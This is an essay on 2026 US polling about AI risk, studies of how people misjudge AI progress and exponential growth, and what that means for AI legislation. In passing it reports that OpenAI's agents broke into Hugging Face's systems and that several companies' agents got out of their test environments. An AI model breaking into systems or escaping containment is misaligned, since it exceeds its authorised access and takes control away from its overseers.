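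CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults that YouGov conducted from September 16 to 18, within a week of Amodei's essay. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted slower development, yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These two preferences are compatible only if China also slows down, or is already developing AI slowly enough that the United States could slow down and still be faster.

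### Is AI developing too fast?

Several pollsters asked whether AI was moving too fast, some before the summer's events and some after. Pew asked in February, YouGov (2026) asked twice in the spring, and the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. The center's respondents could answer "too fast," "about right" or "too slow," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Labow (2026) gives the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

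| 2026 poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | | |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | | 2% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | about 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

(The 65% is an estimate from YouGov's separate figures for Democrats, Republicans and independents.)

From February to September, the share answering "too fast" rose by one point. The margin of error for that difference is about 3.3 points, so the polls are consistent with anything from a small fall to a small rise. The events of the summer apparently changed this answer very little.

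However, differences in the answer options could hide a change. The three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so nearly everyone chose one. In YouGov's second poll, about one person in eight chose none of the three. When a pollster makes it easier to say "not sure," some people who would otherwise have picked "too fast" will say that instead.

Such figures can move without major news. The share fell by about six points between two YouGov polls that asked similar questions three weeks apart. Comparing the first YouGov poll with the AP-NORC poll would suggest that the public became calmer during a summer of AI break-ins.

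People may also answer "too fast" whatever the pace of AI progress, much as people who live on a busy road tend to say that cars go too fast whatever their speed. Like "a lot" in Pew's awareness series, "too fast" is the strongest answer available, so people who already choose it can't give a stronger one if they become more worried.

### Questions about extinction

The share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction ranged from 27% to 73% in 2026, and most of that variation probably came from differences in the questions. YouGov asked in March about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Autumn figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*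 (2026), and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| 2026 poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
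| The Express Tribune's report, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | about two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | "High risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

The Quinnipiac and ABC polls took place within weeks of each other, but Quinnipiac's figure is more than twice ABC's. People can reasonably worry about something they think unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% might tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell ABC that the risk is not high. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 38% were "very concerned," close to ABC's 33%.

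The closest before-and-after comparison is between the 27% who thought extinction likely and the 33% who saw a high risk. Differences in wording and sample could easily account for the six-point gap. Many people would call a one-in-five chance of extinction a high risk without calling extinction likely, and The Argument's poll included only registered voters. Fear may also have grown by a few points between June and October.

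News coverage tended to ignore these distinctions. Landymore (2026) bases the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on a September poll for Politico about whether AI could destroy humanity. Someone can believe it could without being terrified, and a single poll cannot show the change that "now" implies.

### One question that Quinnipiac repeated

Quinnipiac has asked three times, in nearly the same form, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, after the break-ins and the warnings, Quinnipiac found 53%.

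The large increase came before the events that might have explained it. The two-point fall afterwards is well within the margin of error, which was 3.5 points for the September poll alone. If Quinnipiac had skipped the March survey, its polls would have shown a nine-point rise from April 2025 to September 2026, and many people would have attributed it to the Hugging Face incident.

Worry about jobs is a more plausible reason for the earlier rise. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In June, after a series of AI-related job cuts by large companies, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026).

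The Quinnipiac question could still have missed real changes in worry, because it asked about day-to-day life and was poorly suited to detecting fear of a distant catastrophe. An accountant, for example, may have become much more afraid of AI agents in August while still finding her chatbot useful every morning. In the ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but only 49% thought it was bad for them personally.

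### A wider gap between the parties

Democrats and Republicans may have diverged on whether AI is advancing too fast, even if the national figure stayed the same. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was. Labow reports figures of 76% and 54% for September. The gap grew from five points to 22, probably too much to be chance alone, but the two pollsters may have used different rules for classifying independents who lean toward a party.

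Other polls fit this pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have negative effects. By October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told ABC that AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The questions differ, so the wider gaps may come partly from wording. CBS News found in mid-September that views of AI did not closely follow party lines.

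President Trump is a likely cause of any real widening of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. He called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing down, partly because he feared China would gain an advantage. People often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. If some Republicans stopped thinking AI was developing too fast because Trump mocked the idea, or some Democrats started thinking so because they dislike him, their answers changed without their learning anything about AI.

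### What the pollsters did not ask

None of these autumn polls asked what AI can do or how quickly it is improving, so they cannot show whether the news raised situational awareness. Someone who learned from the Hugging Face story that AI agents can work together for days and get into a company's systems on their own could give the same answers as someone who learned only that something had gone wrong with some computers at OpenAI.

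The ABC poll's question about hacking came closest to testing knowledge. 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger listed, including job losses (65%). AI had already hacked such systems by then, so people may have been reporting something they had learned, but they may also have been thinking of ordinary hackers. It is impossible to tell without responses to the same question from the spring.

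A survey that did measure some knowledge happened to overlap with the news. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) covers 5,154 adults surveyed between July 5 and August 1. Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI seems to raise confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge."

During those weeks, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers could therefore compare answers to the same questions from before and after the disclosure, which would avoid differences in wording. They would need to check that the early and late respondents were otherwise alike, since people who answer a survey on its first day may follow the news more closely. The comparison would be informative only if the knowledge questions covered something people could have learned from the news.

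### Whether attention became votes

Before the summer, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought this and still did not rank AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, so only around 7% of those who thought extinction was likely made AI a priority, almost the same share as among voters in general.

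Someone who believes AI will probably end humanity, but that no senator can stop it, has good reason to vote on the price of groceries instead. Other respondents may have meant only that extinction was likely in some distant century.

In late September, 71% of respondents said they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Such a preference is easy to state, and the midterm elections on November 3 tested how much weight voters gave it.

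Poll results on how much AI influenced votes can seem contradictory. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal says AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote." But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters.

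Most of the difference comes from what voters had to choose between. Cygnal ranked the issues that drove people's votes, while the exit poll also let voters rate each issue separately, so they could call as many as they liked important. Head Topics' *Exit Polls Reveal Economy And Affordability Driven Democratic Victory* gives these shares for issues that voters called a crucial or major factor:

| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
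|---|---|
| Affordability | 89% |
| War with Iran | 74% |
| Data centers | 56% |

When voters had to name the most important issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, leaving at most 15% for everything else. Very few people may therefore have voted mainly because of AI, despite the high rating for data centers.

Votes on data centers themselves were much more one-sided. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejecting 13 that would have supported them. These results show what voters want on data centers but give little evidence of how important the issue is to them, because voting on a ballot measure doesn't require weighing it against other concerns, such as food prices.

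Polls about data centers reveal little about awareness of AI progress, since someone who opposes a data center because of its water use may know nothing about the models it runs. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of adults opposed data centers in their communities. When asked for reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry.

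Views on data centers are still connected to views on AI. According to CBS News, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. In the webinar Mills covered, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers. Data centers are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on.

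The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence. Buchanan gave it in conversation, and a voter who feared losing her job to AI may have chosen the economy from Cygnal's list. Voters may also have seen little reason to choose between the parties on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

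## Experiments on what changes people's expectations

Experiments avoid the main weakness of before-and-after polls because researchers randomly choose who receives a piece of information. Experiments so far mostly test simple explanations for why people misjudge AI's progress, such as that nobody has told them how soon AI may advance or that they can't picture exponential growth.

### Telling people that AI may arrive soon

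In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults to find out whether people worry more about AI or want different policies when they read that AI will be able to replace workers sooner. A control group read no forecast. Everyone else read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, with the date randomly set to 2026, 2030 or 2060.

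UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) tested three forecasts of AI progress with different timelines. According to its abstract, shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology, but policy preferences stayed the same.

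Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). This is odd, because the question was about losing jobs within the next decade, as ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* notes. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more believable, but they did not test that. The result could also be chance, since one forecast can pass the significance threshold and another just miss it when their effects are almost the same.

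The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of five or six percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question.

A bigger limitation is that reading a forecast made respondents expect automation only slightly sooner. This shows that a short text with a date in it is a weak way to change minds. It also means the experiment can't show which policies people would want if they came to believe that AI would take over most office work by 2030.

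The subject of a warning may matter more than its date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. These results are about people's willingness to act, not what they know about AI.

### How people generalize from one answer

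Nobody can try an AI model on every task, so people judge it from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they do this. They asked each participant how likely a language model was to answer a question *x* correctly. They then showed the participant how a model had answered a different question, *x′*, and asked for a new estimate for *x*. The change in belief is

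Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where b(x | f) is the first estimate for model *f* and b(x | x′, f) is the second. Vafa and colleagues call the rule that produces the second estimate the human generalization function.

Suppose a man thinks a model has a 70% chance of answering a difficult chemistry question. He sees it get a basic question about colors wrong and lowers his estimate to 40%, so Δ is −30 points. If the model can answer the chemistry question, his new estimate is less accurate than his old one, and he may never ask it about chemistry.

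The percentages are invented, but Vafa and colleagues do discuss this pair of questions. They trained a small language model on their participants' answers to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted that a correct answer about color would rarely affect beliefs about the chemistry question, and that a wrong answer would be more likely to. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, the predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

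The data came from 18,972 pairs of estimates covering 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most pairs chosen at random, people saw no connection and did not change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change.

The main result of one experiment was that seeing a model succeed at one task can make people overconfident about how it will do on another. People who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but Llama-2, a model from Meta, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

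Errors like this can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so she gives it nothing else and it gets every question right. She assumes that the second can do all mathematics, so she gives it all three kinds of question. If she asks them in equal numbers, it gets a third of them wrong.

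To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who wanted to be 99% sure. Scores in the second comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the beliefs came from the trained predictor, not from people talking to GPT-4.

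So people can underestimate and overestimate the same model, depending on which answers they happen to see first.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people make such errors because they assume the same things are difficult for AI as for humans. On that assumption, a model's failure on an easy problem is strong evidence that it is bad at everything, and success on a hard one that it is good at everything.

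They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% and the average person 67%. The problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT, but participants expected them to be. Their confidence in ChatGPT fell as problems got harder for humans, about half as steeply as their confidence in a randomly chosen person did. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

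Practice did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between giving a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% when the AI was described as a "black box," without a name or humanlike behavior. The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people.

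Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed current and expecting parents real answers that missed the point of the question. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

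| After seeing | Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | Used it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes a person might make (451 people) | 49% | 3.3% |
| Mistakes that seemed senseless (454 people) | 39% | 1.3% |

The last column represents about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on real use is uncertain. The effect on choosing the link is better established. Parents who saw the senseless mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though other parents had mostly rated the chatbot's answers very useful.

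A newer experiment did not find the same effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong. The mistakes were in the simplest diagrams for some participants and in the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

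The average bid was 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on hard ones. Chance could easily produce this difference, though the estimate is also consistent with a true effect of about three cents. Mistakes on easy diagrams reduced people's general expectations of AI slightly more, which fits Dreyfuss and Raux's account. The result may be weaker because a five-box diagram with a mistake in it doesn't look stupid the way an answer about baby food does.

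Participants responded surprisingly little even to the number of mistakes. Someone who expected the tool to work as well for them as it had in the demonstration should have valued a try at 45 cents after seeing one mistake in ten, and at 25 cents after seeing five. The average bid fell only from 27 cents to 21. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so some may have doubted their own ability more than the tool's.

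Other experiments also suggest that people form a single overall impression of an AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that beliefs formed on one task carried over to others. This would explain why someone who has used only the old or free models Karpathy describes might dismiss AI's programming ability because her chatbot miscounted the letters in a word.

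### Why growth is hard to picture

Someone who judges today's AI correctly can still misjudge next year's. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend a series of numbers that grew exponentially, each a fixed multiple of the one before. Nine in ten gave answers below half the correct value. Psychologists now call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

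In one example, a pollution index starts at about 3 in 1970 and multiplies by 2.72 every year, rising to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 by 1974. The table continues the series to 1979 in three ways.

| Year | Correct | Adding the last increase (94) each year | Typical intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 1975 | 403 | 242 | 181 |
| 1976 | 1,097 | 336 | 221 |
| 1977 | 2,981 | 430 | 270 |
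| 1978 | 8,103 | 524 | 330 |
| 1979 | 22,026 | 617 | 403 |

The last column uses a formula from *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If a series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb), with α at 1 or slightly more and β usually below 0.2. For example, if b is 1, α is 1 and β is 0.2, people multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and after five years their answer is too low by a factor of 55. Showing people more of the series did not make their answers more accurate.

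Under the same formula, any doubling time feels 1/β times as long. With β at 0.2, a time horizon that doubles every four months would feel as if it doubled every 20 months. If a model has a one-hour horizon today, its successor in two years would have a 64-hour horizon, but people would intuitively expect a little over two hours.

Low answers can be reasonable. A person who knows that pollution can't multiply by 2.7 every year forever has good reason to guess below the formula's result, and so does a forecaster who expects AI developers to run short of chips.

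*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle 2018), a doctoral dissertation, avoided some of that ambiguity by asking people about bank deposits with a guaranteed return. A dollar growing at 50% a year becomes $3,325 after 20 years. The median error was $3,285, so a typical guess was around $40. At 50% a year, 98% of people guessed too low, compared with 61% at 10%.

### Whether growth bias explains views of AI

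Meikle argues that growth bias makes people underestimate AI, but his growth experiment used money, and he did not ask anyone to extend a series of AI results. His evidence on AI is mixed. In September 2017, the median participant expected a computer to beat a professional poker player in 2020, although one had already done so earlier in 2017. People could make that mistake just because they had missed the news.

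When Meikle asked about the future, his participants were no more conservative than specialists. They gave even odds of machines doing most human professions by 2040, while AI experts surveyed a few years earlier had said 2045. If growth bias were the main influence on people's expectations of AI, the participants' date should have been later than the experts'. LEAP's public respondents did give later dates than experts for eight-hour software tasks, but growth bias alone could explain their median of 2037 only if it were extreme. Starting from the three-hour horizon of May 2026 and a four-month doubling time, a β of 0.2 gives a date in 2028, and a date of 2037 requires a β of about 0.04.

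Researchers could test the idea directly by showing all participants METR's series of time horizons but telling half the participants that the numbers were the value of an investment. If both groups guessed later values equally low, the problem would be difficulty predicting exponential growth. If only the group that knew the numbers were about AI guessed low, the reason would more likely be doubts about the technology.

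People explaining the bias can also get the numbers wrong. The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, which publicizes a later paper by Meikle and Bryan Bonner, quotes Meikle as saying that doubling a penny 64 times yields more than $184 billion. The true figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### What worked for COVID-19

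The pandemic prompted researchers to try to correct the bias. *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes people who expected infections to rise by the same number each day when they were doubling every few days. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that correcting this error significantly increased support for social distancing. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated an American experiment with German students. The Germans were about as biased as the Americans, but a short lesson reduced the bias and raised approval of limits on personal contact.

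People who know about the bias still show it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of people asked to estimate case numbers thought that others would guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Describing the growth differently helped more, with "doubling every three days" producing less bias than the equivalent "growing by 26% a day." METR reports its trend as a doubling time, which is probably the better choice.

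Presenting growth as a falling series can also help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people judged falling series much more accurately than rising ones, and about a quarter of them got the numerical versions right. For AI, a falling series could be the price of completing a fixed piece of work.

These results look more hopeful than Menon and Zhang's, but the situations differ. The COVID-19 lessons taught people how to reason about growth, while Menon and Zhang gave their participants a date to accept or reject. Social distancing slows an epidemic, so someone who understands the growth can see what the policy is for. Retraining workers doesn't slow AI, so someone could accept that AI will arrive by 2030 and still think retraining is a waste of money.

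### Conclusions people would rather not accept

People may also resist a forecast because they dislike it. Meikle asked 802 people how intelligent computers were compared with humans and how fast computers were improving, then told them what their answers implied for 50 years later. If someone thought that humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 50% a year, their answers implied that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

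On a seven-point scale, average agreement with such conclusions was 4.29, compared with 4.54 among people who answered the same questions about chimpanzees. Meikle attributes the gap to people not wanting computers to surpass humans but not minding if computers surpass chimpanzees. But people probably rated chimpanzees as less intelligent to begin with, so the two groups would have judged different conclusions. The gap is small enough for that to matter.

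Another of his experiments is more convincing. He asked 639 people how much they agreed with statements such as that computers would be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain statements, 4.15 for versions that included benefits such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 for versions that included harms such as mass unemployment. Some of the drop may reflect an honest view, shared by many economists, that jobs will adapt.

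### A few minutes compared with months of use

Most of the researchers measured these effects in the same session as the text, demonstration or short task that produced them. A reader who dismisses one forecast may react differently after hearing it from several sources, and someone who learns about doubling times may forget them within days. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey can't track how views change over time. Dreyfuss and Raux checked whether parents went on to use Dewey, but not whether their opinion of it lasted.

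A few minutes with a tool are also very different from daily work. An accountant who uses an agent every day for three months sees it succeed and fail hundreds of times on tasks she understands, and may go through two or three new models. Watching ten diagrams can't reproduce that experience. The earlier experiments also used models that are long out of date, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A better trial would give a random half of its participants a strong AI agent to use on real tasks for several months. Researchers would survey everyone at the start, at the end and six months later, asking how long a task the best models can complete now and how long a task they will be able to complete in a year. Studies of citizens' panels also need comparison groups. A panel that hears from experts, watches a demonstration and then debates for a weekend may well change its mind, but researchers can't tell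 which activity caused the change unless other groups get only one or two of the three.

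## Why differences in awareness matter for policy

What people expect of AI matters for policy only if it affects what governments do. People who worry about gaps in awareness usually cite slow lawmaking, the influence of AI companies, the public's right to consent, or the danger of acting in a panic. Critics can reasonably reject a premise of each argument.

### Laws that take effect slowly

On July 6, 2026, Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out when the law's main provisions take effect. The last two columns of the table show how much the time horizon of the best models would grow between the signing and each date if it kept doubling at a steady rate.

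| Date | What begins | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect and large developers must register | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| January 1, 2028 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and hire auditors every year | 23 times | 6 times |
| January 1, 2029 | The state must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents | about 180 times | about 20 times |

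If laws take this long and AI changes greatly in the meantime, rules designed for the AI legislators know will fit badly by the time they apply. Legislators who know the pace and direction of AI progress can allow for the delay.

The delay is longer if officials wait for harm before they begin. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes an open letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The veto may have been right, but officials who require such evidence for every bill add the wait for it to the time it takes to pass and apply a law.

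However, a law can be written to cover AI developed after it passes. SB 315 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The computing used to train leading models roughly triples each year, so the law should still cover the largest ones in 2028. But it could miss smaller models that are as capable as the largest were when Pritzker signed it. If better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in July 2026 would take about 1.8 × 10^25 by January 2028.

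Legislators could instead apply rules to any model with a particular ability, such as completing a day-long hacking task without help. The rules would take effect when a model reached that threshold, whether in 2027 or 2035, so nobody would have to forecast the date. But someone would still have to measure the ability, and METR's tests were already unreliable above 16 hours in May 2026.

Capability thresholds remove the need to guess dates, but legislators would still have to foresee which abilities and harms will matter. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger (Counsel Stack reproduces the text). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, a state emergency official told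 a hearing, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Illinois leaves part of that task to the companies, which must define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and review them at least once a year. Companies know their models best, but they have a reason to set the thresholds high. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews.

Governments could also prepare without committing to a forecast. *Radical Optionality* proposes that they build the capacity to govern AI now and keep a broad range of choices open. The proposal is based on deep uncertainty about what AI will be able to do and a real possibility that within ten years it will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Officials don't need to know when that might happen to see a reason to prepare, but those who are sure it is impossible have little reason to fund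 the preparations.

### Advice from the companies

Officials who make rules for the most capable AI systems need advice from people who understand those systems. If there are few such people, and many work for the companies that build the systems, governments will depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate. This dependence can distort policy only if the companies' interests differ from the public's and officials cannot tell when advice is self-serving.

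Developers' interests differ from the public's. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, and that an accident could cost other people more than the developer could repay.

It is harder to say whether officials can recognize self-serving advice. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) notes that the request came a month after OpenAI learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI may have learned from the incident, and it may also have seen that stricter rules would be more expensive for smaller rivals than for itself. Whatever the motive, officials need to judge whether a proposed rule would make anyone safer, which is hard for those who know little about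 AI.

Officials also cannot discount everything a company says by the same amount. A company gains from expectations of rapid progress when it is raising money and from a belief that its models are harmless when it is resisting a safety law, and it may be doing both at the same time.

Advice from people with a conflict of interest isn't necessarily wrong, and the people closest to AI have often been right about its progress when outsiders expected less. Officials can also hear from rival companies, academics and critics, who have an incentive to expose bad arguments. But these groups can only correct claims they can check, and they can't check most claims about unreleased models.

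### Consent to a risk

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump the car across an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the passengers would refuse. Häggström argues that AI companies impose a risk on eight billion people and, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of them.

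The argument has three premises: exposing people to a grave risk without their permission is wrong, advanced AI is such a risk, and nobody can permit something they don't know about. People disagree most about whether the risk is grave. Häggström thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10%, while most of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 put it below 1% over 50 years.

Even people who accept some risk need to know the trajectory to decide how much they are accepting. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter," a term the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. Aaronson gave his own as 2%. Häggström points out that nobody should apply such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be

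0.98ⁿ

which falls below one half at the 35th release. Someone who agrees to the risk from one model, not knowing that dozens more will follow within a few years, hasn't agreed to the total.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, identified a problem with applying informed consent to whole societies. Each patient can refuse a medical treatment, but if each person could refuse a large engineering project, hardly any project would go ahead. If people can't refuse, calling the arrangement consent is misleading. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He saw neither condition met in August 2025, and AI was still far from the central issue in the midterm elections of November 2026.

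Collective consent may not require voters to know very much. People elect representatives partly so that they don't have to study every risk, and few voters could explain how a nuclear reactor shuts down. Refusing also takes less knowledge than accepting. A patient can turn down an operation she doesn't understand, but her agreement means little unless somebody has explained it to her. So when poorly informed people tell pollsters that they want AI companies to slow down, their answer is better evidence that the companies lack permission than equally uninformed support would be that they have it.

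People who would face restrictions can make a similar demand. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think many opponents of SB 1047 had this objection in mind. On this view, if a government bans a kind of model because it expects superintelligence, it owes an explanation to programmers who don't share that expectation.

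Both sides can agree that public debate should come early. Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, published by Tech Policy Press, that if the public waits until AGI is close, it may lose its chance to shape the pursuit of AGI or to decide whether democracies should allow it at all. They argue this even though they accept that AGI may be some way off and that AI's present harms are more pressing.

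### Acting after a shock

If officials learn where AI is heading only when something goes badly wrong, they may have to act within days, with poor information and a frightened public. People who make this argument assume that a shock is likely, that hurried measures are worse than planned ones, and that officials who saw it coming would prepare.

The first months of COVID-19 are a comparison. When infections double every three days, a two-week delay lets them grow about 25-fold. The time horizon would grow by roughly as much in 18 months if it doubled every four months. Many governments that had done little in February 2020 closed schools and businesses within days in March.

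The comparison with COVID-19 fails in an important way, because each infection is a harm in itself, while a longer time horizon is an ability people can use well or badly. Staying at home also directly slowed the growth in infections, but it is much less clear which emergency measure would make AI safer. Knowing about a danger also doesn't guarantee preparation. Experts had warned of pandemics for decades before 2020, yet many governments were badly prepared.

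A shock can produce an overly broad proposal, as in an older case that Narayanan and Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Legislators eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The normal legislative process corrected the mistake, but that took time, which officials may not have if an AI system is still causing damage.

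So far, governments have not overreacted to AI incidents in this way. After a summer in which several companies' AI agents got out of their test environments, the most visible federal responses by mid-October were a voluntary accord with AI companies and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A worse incident could provoke a harsher response, but these incidents warned officials without forcing them to act immediately.

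### Majorities that already want rules

Most Americans support AI safety rules although few know how fast AI is improving, so public ignorance may not be delaying legislation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 78% chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, which 8% chose. More than 80% of respondents in each party agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

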